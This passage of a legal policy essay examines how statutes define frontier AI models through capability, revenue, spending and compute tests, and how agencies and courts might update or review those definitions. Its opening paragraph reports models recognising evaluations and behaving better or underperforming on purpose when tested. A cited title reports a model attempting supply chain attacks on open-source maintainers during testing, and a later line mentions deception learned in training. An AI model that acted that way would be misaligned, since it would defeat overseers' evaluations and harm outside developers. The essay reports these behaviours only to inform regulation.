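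Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes, records more signs than before that the model knew it was under evaluation. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would elsewhere, or perform worse than it can. A failed test is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability. Test recognition doesn't cast doubt on AISI's main finding, since a model can't fake breaking into a secure network. A definition could treat success as proof of a capability but require more than one failed test to show its absence.

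### Who decides

Under both state laws, developers with annual revenue above $500 million choose their own capability thresholds. They must publish a framework that describes how they define and assess these thresholds, but no official has to approve it. In New York, a developer that violates its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The penalty makes the framework enforceable, but it also gives developers a reason to set thresholds high or word them loosely.

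Companies sometimes report that their models have crossed thresholds the companies set themselves. Gooding notes in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI says it strengthened its safeguards in 2025 as its models approached the "High" level for biology.

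People can disagree about whether even a numerical threshold has been met. Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is met when capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic said in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that it already has.

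Cotra works at METR and based that view partly on her colleagues' published investigation, without seeing the unredacted version. The investigators had unusual access to the company, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative. Both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain how to interpret even that evidence. The public would not necessarily learn more under SB 53, which lets developers redact trade secrets from the documents it requires if they describe and justify the redactions.

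The EU gives more of the decision to officials. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists, so a developer can't avoid the category just by interpreting its own test results generously, though this doesn't make the evidence any clearer.

### Catastrophe compared with a lost election

The "foreseeable and material risk" standard requires a prediction, as did the clauses that courts rejected in election deepfake laws. Hawaii's law required speakers to judge the risk that a picture would change votes, and California's depended on whether it was "reasonably likely" to hurt a candidate. The chance that a model will contribute to 50 deaths is at least as hard to estimate, and probably harder, because elections happen every year and there are hardly any past AI catastrophes to learn from.

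But the forecast has different consequences under these laws. In Hawaii, someone who misjudged the risk could become a criminal for posting a picture. A developer doesn't break SB 53 or the RAISE Act by having a model that poses a catastrophic risk, but it does if it fails to publish a framework, follow it or report incidents, or if it makes materially misleading statements. The main planning duties fall on rich companies that test their models anyway, while Hawaii's law applied to anyone with a social media account. The predicted harms also differ, since nobody has a right to help cause a mass poisoning, but it is lawful to persuade people to vote against a governor.

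One clause in both states' laws comes closer to the speech cases because it forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Suppose a company tells the public its new model poses no such risk, and a regulator thinks a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster is material. The company's liability would then depend on the meaning of "material," which the legislature did not define. An exception for reasonable statements made in good faith should protect an honest company. The uncertainty would be much more serious if a legislature used the same definition in a crime or to ban a model's release.

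### Covering whatever is new

Legislators could avoid listing dangers by covering models that regulators do not yet understand. *Legal Considerations* calls this an "epistemic element" and finds a precedent in US chemicals law. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies make or have made in the country. Anything not on the list is "new", and a company needs permission to manufacture it. An AI model would leave the frontier category once regulators knew enough about it, and legislators would not have to amend the statute.

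Such a definition is attractive because it could cover a danger nobody has thought of. A chemist can tell whether a compound is new by checking whether it is on a list, but every AI model would count as new by that test, including last month's model after a little extra training. The definition therefore has to be limited to models that are new in some way that matters. To identify them, regulators need either a proxy, such as compute, or an official who examines the model.

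The closest alternative is to compare a model with known ones. Van Arsdale and Frazier (2023), in *Defining "Frontier AI"*, point to generic drugs, which get a less rigorous review if the manufacturer shows that they are similar enough in composition and risk to an approved drug. An AI law could similarly reduce the duties for a model if the developer, who has the evidence, shows that it closely resembles one regulators have already examined.

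The May 2024 version of SB 1047 compared models with those of a fixed year, while the EU compares them with the most advanced models at the time. If the standard changes over time, a model can drop out of the category when other models surpass it, even though it can still be used to break into the same networks. Comparing overall performance is also not enough, because two models with the same average benchmark score may differ widely in how well they answer questions about viruses.

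Critics can fairly reply that both approaches need an official decision. The chemicals list and the generic drug system work because an agency decides which products are known or similar. A capability clause also needs somebody to choose the test, the user and how to treat safeguards, and California and New York have mostly left those choices to the developer. If a legislature gives them to an official instead, it also has to decide how to treat models awaiting a decision. If the agency is slow, a rule that treats every model as dangerous until cleared burdens developers, while the opposite rule puts the public at risk.

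## Defining the regulated company

California and New York let developers judge what their own models can do, but both states use annual revenue to decide which developers have the heaviest duties. A legislature could go further and define the regulated company instead of the regulated model.

### The Carnegie proposal

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), published in July 2025 by the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, is the main proposal of this kind. It argues that a frontier AI law should cover large developers as organisations, whichever models they are training.

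Their sample wording covers any person or organisation that "has spent more than $1 billion in the prior calendar year" on certain AI research and development, or plans to spend that much in the current year. The research must be on advanced models that train on large, varied datasets, and its express or foreseeable aim must be a model that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, with abilities "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition".

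A spending test therefore still needs a description of the technology. The phrase about human cognition is vague, but this matters less than it would in a pure capability test, because a company that spends $5 billion a year on chatbots knows the law covers it. A carmaker that spends $900 million on self-driving software and $300 million on a general assistant for drivers would find it harder to tell whether it is covered. Its total is above the threshold, but probably only the $300 million counts.

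Ball and Ramakrishnan begin their case against model-based rules with o1-mini, a small model OpenAI released in 2024. It outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but almost certainly used too little training compute for SB 1047 to have covered it. Counting compute also raises difficult questions. If a training run fails and the developer restarts it, does the repeated work count twice? If a model keeps learning after release, does all its later use count as training? If a covered model generates a more efficient design, does the law cover a small model built on that design?

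A rule about models can also miss dangers that come from how a company behaves. A developer might let a foreign government steal the algorithm behind its best models, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Two models can be dangerous together even if neither is dangerous alone. For example, a highly capable agent with no knowledge of biological weapons might have access to a weaker model that has that knowledge.

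The proposal's most persuasive argument is that a law triggered by the discovery of a dangerous capability gives developers a reason not to look for one. If the law instead covers a developer because of its budget, the developer can't gain an exemption by not looking.

Rules about how people use AI have a different weakness, because users can't detect or correct a tendency to deceive that a model learned in training. Such rules can also burden many more people. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite HB 1709, a Texas bill on AI systems that affect access to jobs, loans and other services. They think an employer might have needed a written impact assessment to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the post. That is a fair criticism of the bill's very broad definition of "decision", but a narrower law on uses, such as a ban on using AI to write malware, would burden few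 people.

Some proponents of regulating AI developers as institutions compare them to banks, which US law largely regulates that way, and contrast them with drug makers, which need approval for each product. A drug on a pharmacy shelf rarely becomes riskier because of something its maker does later, whereas a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky. The comparison with banks suits a chatbot that its developer runs and keeps updating. An open-weight model is more like the drug, because the developer can't change the copies that people have downloaded.

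### Revenue, spending and affiliates

SB 53 has two tiers of developers. Under the text reproduced by AGORA, every frontier developer must publish a short report on each new frontier model, including details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. It must also publish its safety framework and summaries of its risk assessments, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. According to the California State Assembly analysis, legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to address opponents' concerns.

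An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. Suppose a laboratory earns $80 million a year and its parent company earns $2 billion from selling phones. The laboratory counts as large because the law adds the two figures. If the phone company held only a 20% stake and did not control the laboratory, the law would not add its revenue.

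New York's RAISE Act originally covered developers with at least $100 million in compute spending, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The governor objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to the firm's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment replaced the spending test with a revenue test.

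The New York State Legislature copied California's $500 million figure and definition of an affiliate, but added its own provisions. Large developers must file a statement of who owns them, renew it at least every two years and pay a share of the regulator's costs. The Act exempts accredited New York universities when they do academic research on AI. Its main penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so smaller frontier developers would not face those fines for failing to publish their reports.

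Illinois adopted the same revenue figure in July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) adds that Illinois is the first of the three states to require an annual independent audit.

Revenue shows roughly whether a company can afford auditors and lawyers, while AI spending is a better guide to whether it might build something dangerous. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July, used both measures. To count as large, a frontier developer and its affiliates needed more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. A "very large" developer needed more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan,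 2026) explains that a very large developer would have had to hire a licensed outside verifier with access to its unredacted records. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts it among three serious proposals before Congress.

### Four companies under three tests

These companies and their figures are invented:

- a rich company with $20 billion in annual revenue that spends $4 billion a year on general-purpose AI, but has never used more than 6 × 10^25 operations to train a model
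- a start-up that has earned $30 million in its lifetime, spent $1.5 billion on AI last year and used 2 × 10^26 operations to train a highly capable model
- a software company with $2 billion in annual revenue that spends $40 million and 10^24 operations on modifying another company's open-weight frontier model
- a foreign laboratory that earns $900 million and spends $400 million on AI every year, and offers customers in New York and California a model it trained with 2 × 10^26 operations

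| Company | Carnegie sample wording | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich company with an efficient model | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Start-up | Covered | Basic duties only | Basic duties only |
| Software company | Not covered | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| Foreign laboratory | Not covered | Covered as large | Covered as large |

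The state laws do not cover the rich company because their revenue test applies only to developers that have crossed the compute threshold. Even if the company trained one larger model, its safety framework would have to cover only its frontier models and could leave out the efficient ones. Despite the term "large frontier developer", these laws mostly regulate models, and a developer's revenue affects how much it must do.

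The start-up, by contrast, spends heavily but earns little. New York's original test would have classed it as large if it spent at least $100 million on compute. The FRONTIER Act's July version would not have, because the start-up's revenue is $20 million below the threshold. The tests also differ in when they apply. If the start-up earned $3 billion in 2027, it would become large under SB 53 only in January 2028. Under the FRONTIER Act, the totals would have been recalculated every month. The Carnegie wording counts planned spending, so it can apply before training begins.

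The software company is not a frontier developer, whatever its revenue, because it used too little compute of its own. This is true even if it removed the model's safeguards. These tests can cover only the company that released the original model, and only if it was large enough.

New York's Act applies to frontier models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, so training a model abroad does not exempt the foreign laboratory. Its revenue test also counts sales outside the United States. The Carnegie wording does not cover this laboratory, which never spends $1 billion in a single year. A spending threshold also favours developers in places with lower wages, or with free access to a government's chips, since they can do the same work for less. A state may struggle to check a private foreign company's accounts and to collect a fine from it, whichever test the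 state uses.

### Small developers, harmless work and restructuring

The most serious objection to a company test is that a small developer may build something dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that models well behind the frontier might one day help many people make biological weapons, but reply that the leading companies would still pose distinct risks and need their own rules. For everyone else, they admit that they "do not have any very good answer". They suggest making critical infrastructure more resilient, and warn that strict limits on possessing models would threaten personal liberty.

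In SB 53's findings, California's legislators similarly concede that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that the state may then need more legislation. Company tests only delay this problem, and the delay may be short. If training keeps getting about six times as efficient each year, matching a run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $28 million in two years.

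A company test can also cover harmless work. For example, a developer might spend $1 billion and produce only a mediocre model. Arnold and Bernardo (2025) argue in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that the distinctive problems of foundation models come from the models, "not their creators". They prefer a compute threshold combined with capability tests, and would protect small businesses through exemptions or lighter duties.

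Their preference depends on compute remaining a good guide to risk, and Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* gives reason to doubt that it will. Model tests can also cover a lot of ordinary work. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's compute threshold by the end of 2028, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten US companies at the frontier. Covering one disappointing project among ten companies seems a small burden if the duty is to disclose information, but it would be a larger one if the law required a licence.

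Companies might also restructure to avoid the law, for instance by dividing a $1.8 billion research budget among three subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, including the common control tests in banking law. They add that evasion would be easy to notice in such a small industry. The affiliate clauses address the simplest version by combining revenue, so three subsidiaries with $300 million each would count as having $900 million.

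SB 53 counts affiliates' combined revenue but not their combined compute, so two subsidiaries could split a training run and argue that neither was a frontier developer. New York's definition of a "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert", which should defeat that argument and also cover independent partners who deliberately split a project.

Companies may also use accounting tricks to stay under a spending threshold. The FRONTIER Act counted AI spending however a company recorded it for tax or financial reporting, and it measured spending over 36 months, so companies had little to gain from delaying an invoice until the next year. Revenue is harder to manipulate because few companies want to earn less. But a developer that relies on investors' money and gives its models away may have almost no revenue.

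### Exempting speakers and exempting small firms

Exemptions based on the speaker's identity have caused more trouble in deepfake laws. Hawaii's exemptions for broadcasters and platforms added to its law's constitutional problems, and Judge Mendez faulted California's label rule for singling out certain speakers. Courts distrust such distinctions because a legislature can use them to favour the messages that certain speakers usually deliver.

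Size thresholds are common in business regulation. Many US financial institutions face different rules depending on their size, and the main federal law against job discrimination exempts employers with fewer than 15 workers. A company's political views don't depend on whether its revenue is $400 million or $600 million, so a revenue test gives a court less reason to suspect that the legislature is targeting an opinion.

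That reasoning is weaker when the duty concerns speech. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a tax on ink and paper partly because an exemption meant only a few large newspapers paid it. Requiring large developers to publish statements about risk is closer to that case than requiring them to protect their models from theft.

### Using a company test alone or with a model test

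A legal test based only on the company can be enough when the duty concerns the organisation, such as a duty to guard its algorithms, vet its staff or disclose how it uses AI internally. These duties make sense whatever models the company is training. A duty to run expensive safety evaluations before a release also needs a legal test based on the model. Otherwise, a large developer would have to check every small translation model for its ability to help make weapons.

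Drafters must also decide how to join the two tests. SB 53 joins them with "and", so the revenue test can only remove companies from the top tier. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a hybrid in which training one model above 10^26 operations would bring all of a company's risky activities under the law, including its work on smaller models. That would cover a developer whose best models are often its efficient ones, as long as it had crossed the threshold at least once.

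Joining the tests with "or" would cover more companies. A law for developers that either spend more than $1 billion a year or have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations would cover the rich company, the start-up and the foreign laboratory. The legislature could still give the start-up lighter duties. The law would miss the software company, because modifying its model takes little money or compute. To cover that company, the law would need a clause about what the modified model can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan would consider such a clause for models that clearly show highly dangerous capabilities, but they urge caution while experts still disagree about what counts as evidence of them.

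## Keeping a definition current

Revenue and compute thresholds go out of date. A legislature can update them by passing a new law, but that is slow, so drafters often specify in the statute who may change the definition and how.

| Device | Example | Who can change the result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | SB 53's 10^26 operations | The legislature | Ages until a new law passes |
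| Number an agency may alter | Final SB 1047, from 2027 (vetoed) | An agency | The agency can't switch to a different measure |
| Broad standard with agency detail | Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | An agency, within the standard | Officials have a lot of discretion |
| Scheduled review | SB 53's yearly review | The legislature, after a recommendation | Nobody has to act on it |
| Expiry | First definition in the final SB 1047 | Whoever must write the replacement | Leaves a gap if nobody writes one |
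| Rebuttable presumption | EU AI Act | A provider with evidence about its model | No help with models below the line |

According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier round of amendments to SB 1047 would have let a new state division update the definition of a covered model from 2027. The final bill combined an expiry date, agency updates and a fallback. The first definition expired at the end of 2026, and the state's Government Operations Agency was to choose new compute thresholds. If it missed the date, the old definition stayed in force until the agency acted. Without that fallback, the law could have had nothing to apply to, and companies would have had a reason to delay the replacement.

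*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that the agency could have changed only the compute figures. The $100 million cost test was in the statute, and a model had to meet both tests. If a dangerous model had cost $60 million to train, the agency could not have covered it, however low it set the compute threshold. Executive Order 14110 gave the Commerce Department much more discretion. It told the department to write and regularly update the whole "set of technical conditions" for the reporting duties, so the department could have dropped compute altogether.

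### The supercomputer threshold

US export controls on supercomputers show why it matters whether officials update a threshold's number or change what it measures. Officials measured a machine's speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Between 1991 and January 2001 they raised the threshold more than 400-fold, almost doubling it each year on average. *Legal Considerations* explains that the Clinton administration kept revising the figure because an outdated one would have harmed American computer makers.

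Those increases accounted for faster machines but not for clusters of cheap computers. The controls were ineffective at best for several years before the government abandoned the measure in 2006.

If a frontier model law lets an agency change only the number in its training compute threshold, the agency could update that number every year and still miss models that gain most of their ability from running longer after release.

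### Brussels and Sacramento

Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission amend the compute threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators. The Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. Under Article 97, a change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, objects within three months. Either body can extend that period by another three months.

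California's SB 53 gives no official a comparable power. The state's Department of Technology reviews the definitions each year and recommends any changes, but the legislature has to pass a new statute to adopt them. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an article for the Center for Data Innovation, prefers the EU's approach for this reason.

Neither procedure had changed a threshold when Maldonado compared the laws in the second half of 2026. The EU's figure was still 10^25 operations and California's was still 10^26. The Commission had, however, affected coverage through its 2025 guidelines on which operations to count, because counting more operations can put a model over a fixed threshold. In California, the official review proposed baseline standards for all AI companies in November 2026, but the legislature still has to act on it.

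### How quickly a US agency can act

A federal agency that wants to change a binding definition must normally go through notice and comment. It publishes the proposed rule, gives the public time to comment, responds to the comments and publishes a final version, which takes effect at least 30 to 60 days later. Economically significant rules also go to a White House office for review, which typically adds several months.

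Van Arsdale and Frazier report that rulemaking takes an average of 1.5 years at the Department of Transportation and 3.5 years at the Food and Drug Administration, though a minor update may take less time. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given level of performance falls about 15-fold in a year and a half. A compute threshold that matches that level of performance when the agency proposes it could therefore be about 15 times too high by the time the rule is final.

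An agency can skip some or all of these steps for "good cause". In October 2023 the Commerce Department waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule against selling certain advanced AI chips to China. Van Arsdale and Frazier also mention an agency that relied on the exception for decades to issue weekly limits on farm produce, because it couldn't predict markets and weather a month ahead. A yearly update is foreseeable, so it fits poorly under an exception for cases where normal procedure is impracticable, though AI regulators might argue that algorithms, like markets and weather, can't be predicted.

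It would be safer for Congress to write a faster procedure into the statute. Congress can set deadlines, or allow an interim rule that takes effect before the public comments on it. It can also adopt a standard that somebody else maintains, along with future versions of that standard. Federal law defines "drug" partly by reference to the United States Pharmacopoeia, a reference work on medicines, and toy safety law similarly adopts an industry standard. But an agency writing a regulation must specify one version of a standard and can't automatically adopt the next.

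### Loper Bright and the small electric motor

For four decades, the *Chevron* doctrine, named after a 1984 case, required federal courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, including any vague definitions in it. The Supreme Court ended the doctrine in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). Courts now decide for themselves what a statute means, and they give weight to an agency's view only as far as they find it persuasive.

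*Legal Considerations* illustrates the change with a dispute over motors. An energy conservation statute told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors" and defined the term, but the definition didn't settle every case. In 2010 the department issued a more detailed definition, which covered motors from 0.25 to 3 horsepower. A trade association of manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor of more than 1 horsepower isn't small.

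In 2011 the court found the statute ambiguous on that point and the department's reading reasonable. Under *Chevron*, the department therefore won without having to show that its reading was the better one.

The statute never expressly told the department to define the term. If the case arose today, the department could still argue that its power to set standards for small motors implies a power to decide which motors are small. If the court disagreed, it would choose whichever of the two definitions fitted the statute better, and the manufacturers would have a real chance of winning.

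The same could happen with a frontier model. Suppose Congress enacted the test from the May 2024 version of SB 1047, which covered any model that its developer could expect to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations, but didn't authorise anyone to work out how much compute this takes each year. If an agency then announced that the figure for 2027 was 10^25, a developer with a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations could sue. The agency would be in the Energy Department's position, but without *Chevron* to rely on.

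Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting in *Loper Bright*, predicted that courts would "play a commanding role" in deciding which rules constrain AI. That probably overstates the decision's effect, because Congress can still expressly tell an agency to define a term and update the definition. But an express power covers only what it mentions. An agency authorized to update a computing-power threshold might not be able to switch to test results when compute stops being informative, and would then have to keep using an outdated metric, as MTOPS became.

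### How much Congress may hand over

The obvious solution is a broad grant of power, such as "the agency shall define frontier model". Two other doctrines make that risky.

The *major questions* doctrine, which the Supreme Court first named in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), requires an agency to have clear authorisation from Congress before it claims power over a matter of great economic or political significance. Van Arsdale and Frazier think that defining frontier AI could plausibly count as such a matter in some contexts. An agency that used a general power over product safety to require licences for AI models would be easy to challenge under the doctrine. An express instruction from Congress to define the models that need a licence should mostly answer the objection.

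The *nondelegation* doctrine applies even when the authorisation is clear. Congress may not give away its legislative power, so it has to supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The test is lenient, and courts have accepted instructions as vague as to make rules that are "generally fair and equitable". The Supreme Court has used the doctrine to strike down statutes only twice, both times in 1935.

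Justice Neil Gorsuch proposed a stricter test in 2019, under which Congress would make all the relevant policy decisions and agencies would fill in details. A majority of the Court has not adopted it. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court upheld a fund for telephone and internet services and rejected the argument that Congress had to set a numerical limit on what the agency could collect. A law that left the compute figure to an agency but explained what the figure was for would probably survive a similar challenge.

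Congress must give an agency more guidance when it grants the agency more power. *Legal Considerations* notes that Congress does not have to give any direction on a minor technical term but must give substantial guidance on a rule that could affect the national economy. Congress can therefore give less guidance on a definition that determines who files a yearly report than on one that determines who may release a model. These limits apply to federal agencies, and state courts apply their own rules to state agencies.

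### The federal proposals

The July 2026 U.S. House of Representatives version of the FRONTIER Act does not let the regulator change its main definition. It fixes the frontier model threshold at 10^26 operations and copies most of California's definition of catastrophic risk. It also sets revenue and spending figures for large developers. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise these figures by regulation but not lower them.

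That restriction conflicts with the instructions in the same clause. The Under Secretary must set each threshold to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and no others, taking into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold. The Under Secretary would have to consider them every two years but could not lower the threshold in response.

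One argument for a one-way power is that only Congress can then bring new companies under the law. But it also writes the political bias towards higher thresholds into the statute. Any change would also take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. A delay helps developers whom a new rule is about to cover, but this power can only release developers from the law, so the delay just postpones their release.

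The bill left more of the substance to the Under Secretary and private organisations. Within 180 days the Under Secretary had to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks and criteria for when a change to a model is substantial enough to need a new risk assessment. Private verification organisations would propose their own benchmarks and methods, and a plan for keeping them up to date. The Under Secretary would license these organisations and would have to revoke a licence if technology made the holder's methods obsolete. This is a sensible way to handle tests that stop working, since a test can be replaced without changing the definition. But it requires a capable regulator, which the bill hardly provides, according to the title of a post on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.

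Hashim and colleagues say Representative Lori Trahan's revised version sets no binding federal safety standards and is the least prescriptive of the three current proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to 3 December 2026, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The definition matters more under a licensing law, because a developer that only just falls within it can't release its model until officials agree.

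The draft SAFE AI Act would leave the most to officials. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, could require companies to stay within limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" and to maintain "meaningful human oversight". Researchers disagree about how to measure capabilities, so an official who limits their growth would in practice also be choosing the measure. Under the reasoning in the nondelegation cases, a power that broad needs fairly detailed guidance in the statute.

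In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the draft's sponsor Sara Jacobs promises a law "built to adapt as the technology changes", while fellow sponsor Celeste Maloy promises companies "clear rules". A law can do both if it changes on a known schedule. But most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months, long enough for any compute figure in the draft to need revision before it first applied.

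### Notice, accountability and capture

A definition that can be changed easily is harder for companies to comply with. Suppose a developer begins a training run in January that will use 8 × 10^25 operations, below a threshold of 10^26. In March the agency lowers the threshold to 5 × 10^25. If the change applies at once, the developer must either stop a run that may have cost tens of millions of dollars or quickly assemble tests and paperwork it had not planned for. Making changes on a fixed date, with six months' warning, removes most of this problem but keeps the old figure in force for six more months.

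Accountability is harder to arrange. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that a 2025 bill would have let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition of an advanced AI system, but only Congress could have put it into effect, by joint resolution. The Secretary could therefore have done little more than recommend a change. In the EU, a change takes effect unless elected bodies block it. Since legislatures usually do nothing, the choice of default largely decides whether the definition will ever change. For a technical threshold, the EU's default seems better, as long as the Commission has to publish its reasons.

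Regulated companies may also capture the process. An agency that wants to know how quickly training is becoming more efficient has to ask the developers, who hold the data but also have a stake in the answer. Maldonado would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on capabilities and update it regularly "in consultation with the private sector". Some consultation is unavoidable, but a company consulted about a test can push for one that measures what its rivals' models do well. Borrowing an outside standard doesn't avoid this, because the people who write the standard then decide whom the law covers, and they may work for the companies. A fixed number is harder for companies to influence once it is law, but they can lobby just as hard while the legislature is choosing it.

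### Why speech crimes can delegate less

Election deepfake laws also become outdated, so a legislature might want an agency to update those too. Criminal penalties alone don't rule that out. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld a law under which people went to prison for offenses involving drugs that the Attorney General had temporarily banned. Congress had passed the law because chemists kept altering banned drugs slightly to get around the list.

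Speech is different because an official's choice of what to cover can favour one side. Suppose a state election board could add new kinds of synthetic media to the definition of a deepfake crime, and a month before an election it added AI-generated cartoons, which the governor's opponents had been using effectively. Even if the board acted honestly, nobody could be sure of that, and the cartoonists would probably stop posting until after the election. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court struck down a Rhode Island system in which a commission told distributors which books it considered objectionable for young people. The commission couldn't punish anyone itself, but distributors withdrew the books.

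Changes to a definition are also more likely to reach AI companies than people who share deepfakes. The few companies that train frontier models employ people to read new regulations, and a company that misses one usually faces a fine. Someone who shares a clip of a candidate has probably never looked at an election board's website. The courts in Hawaii and California already objected that speakers couldn't tell what the statutes covered, and a definition that changed between elections would make this worse.

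A legislature should define the crime in a deepfake law itself, but it can delegate the technical parts, such as the file format for the hidden marks that AI companies must add. New technology should rarely force it to amend the definition, because wording such as "computer-generated or technological means" covers future tools, and a new image generator doesn't change what it means to falsely depict a candidate saying something.

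## How courts would test a frontier model definition

Courts choose a constitutional test based on what a law makes people do, so challenging a definition means challenging the duty that relies on it. A court could uphold a threshold of 10^26 operations in a law on computer security and strike down the same threshold in a law on what chatbots may say. No court appears to have ruled on a definition of a frontier model, so predictions have to rest on rulings about other laws.

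### Restrictions on what a model may produce

The election deepfake rulings would apply most directly to a law that forbids a model to produce certain content. If the law defines that content by its subject or message, a court would probably apply strict scrutiny. Section 230, which defeated California's platform law, would probably protect developers less than platforms, because a model generates its own answers.

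Strict scrutiny wouldn't defeat every such law. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a federal ban on giving terrorist groups training and expert advice, although it accepted that the ban restricted speech because of its content. A ban on detailed help with nerve agents would have a similar justification.

The definition of a covered model would then matter more, because courts applying strict scrutiny count it against a law if it leaves out conduct that causes the same harm. If the ban applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a developer could point out that some of Anthropic's most capable 2026 models used less, and ask why the same recipe was legal when it came from one of them. The threshold works as a first filter for paperwork requirements, but here it would be evidence against the ban.

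### Whether a model is speech

All of this assumes that the law restricts speech. There is a good argument that source code is speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it. The court applied intermediate scrutiny because the law targeted what the program did when run.

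Weights, the numbers a model learns in training, fit these cases less well because nobody can read an idea from a file of 400 billion numbers the way a programmer can learn a method from source code. Still, researchers publish weights so that others can study them, and a musical score counts as speech even though most people can't read one. Even if weights are speech, *Corley* suggests that a law aimed at what the weights do would face only intermediate scrutiny.

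The majority in *Moody v. NetChoice* treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as the platform's own expression. A developer that trains a model to be even-handed can claim to make similar choices about its outputs. Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned in a concurrence whether this still holds once a company leaves the judgement to AI. In 2025, at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to treat a chatbot's words as speech, but she let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech. That right seems the firmer basis for protecting outputs, because it doesn't depend on finding a human author.

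xAI has made the broadest claim, in a lawsuit over Colorado's AI Act of 2024. The Act required developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. According to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration's Challenge to CO's AI Law & More* (2026), xAI argued that an AI model is itself a form of protected expression. The company also says the Act would force developers to re-engineer outputs to suit the state's viewpoint, the National Law Review reports.

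In Minnesota, by contrast, xAI said that Grok's users create its images. Both positions can be true, since a developer might express itself through a model's design and a user through a request. The Colorado argument still seems too broad, because a lender also makes choices when it designs a credit-scoring formula, and discrimination law has long applied to those formulas.

### Duties to publish and report

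The lenient test for compulsory disclosures about a company's own products or services comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). A lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to mention those costs. The test covers only "purely factual and uncontroversial" information, and the disclosure requirement must not be unduly burdensome.

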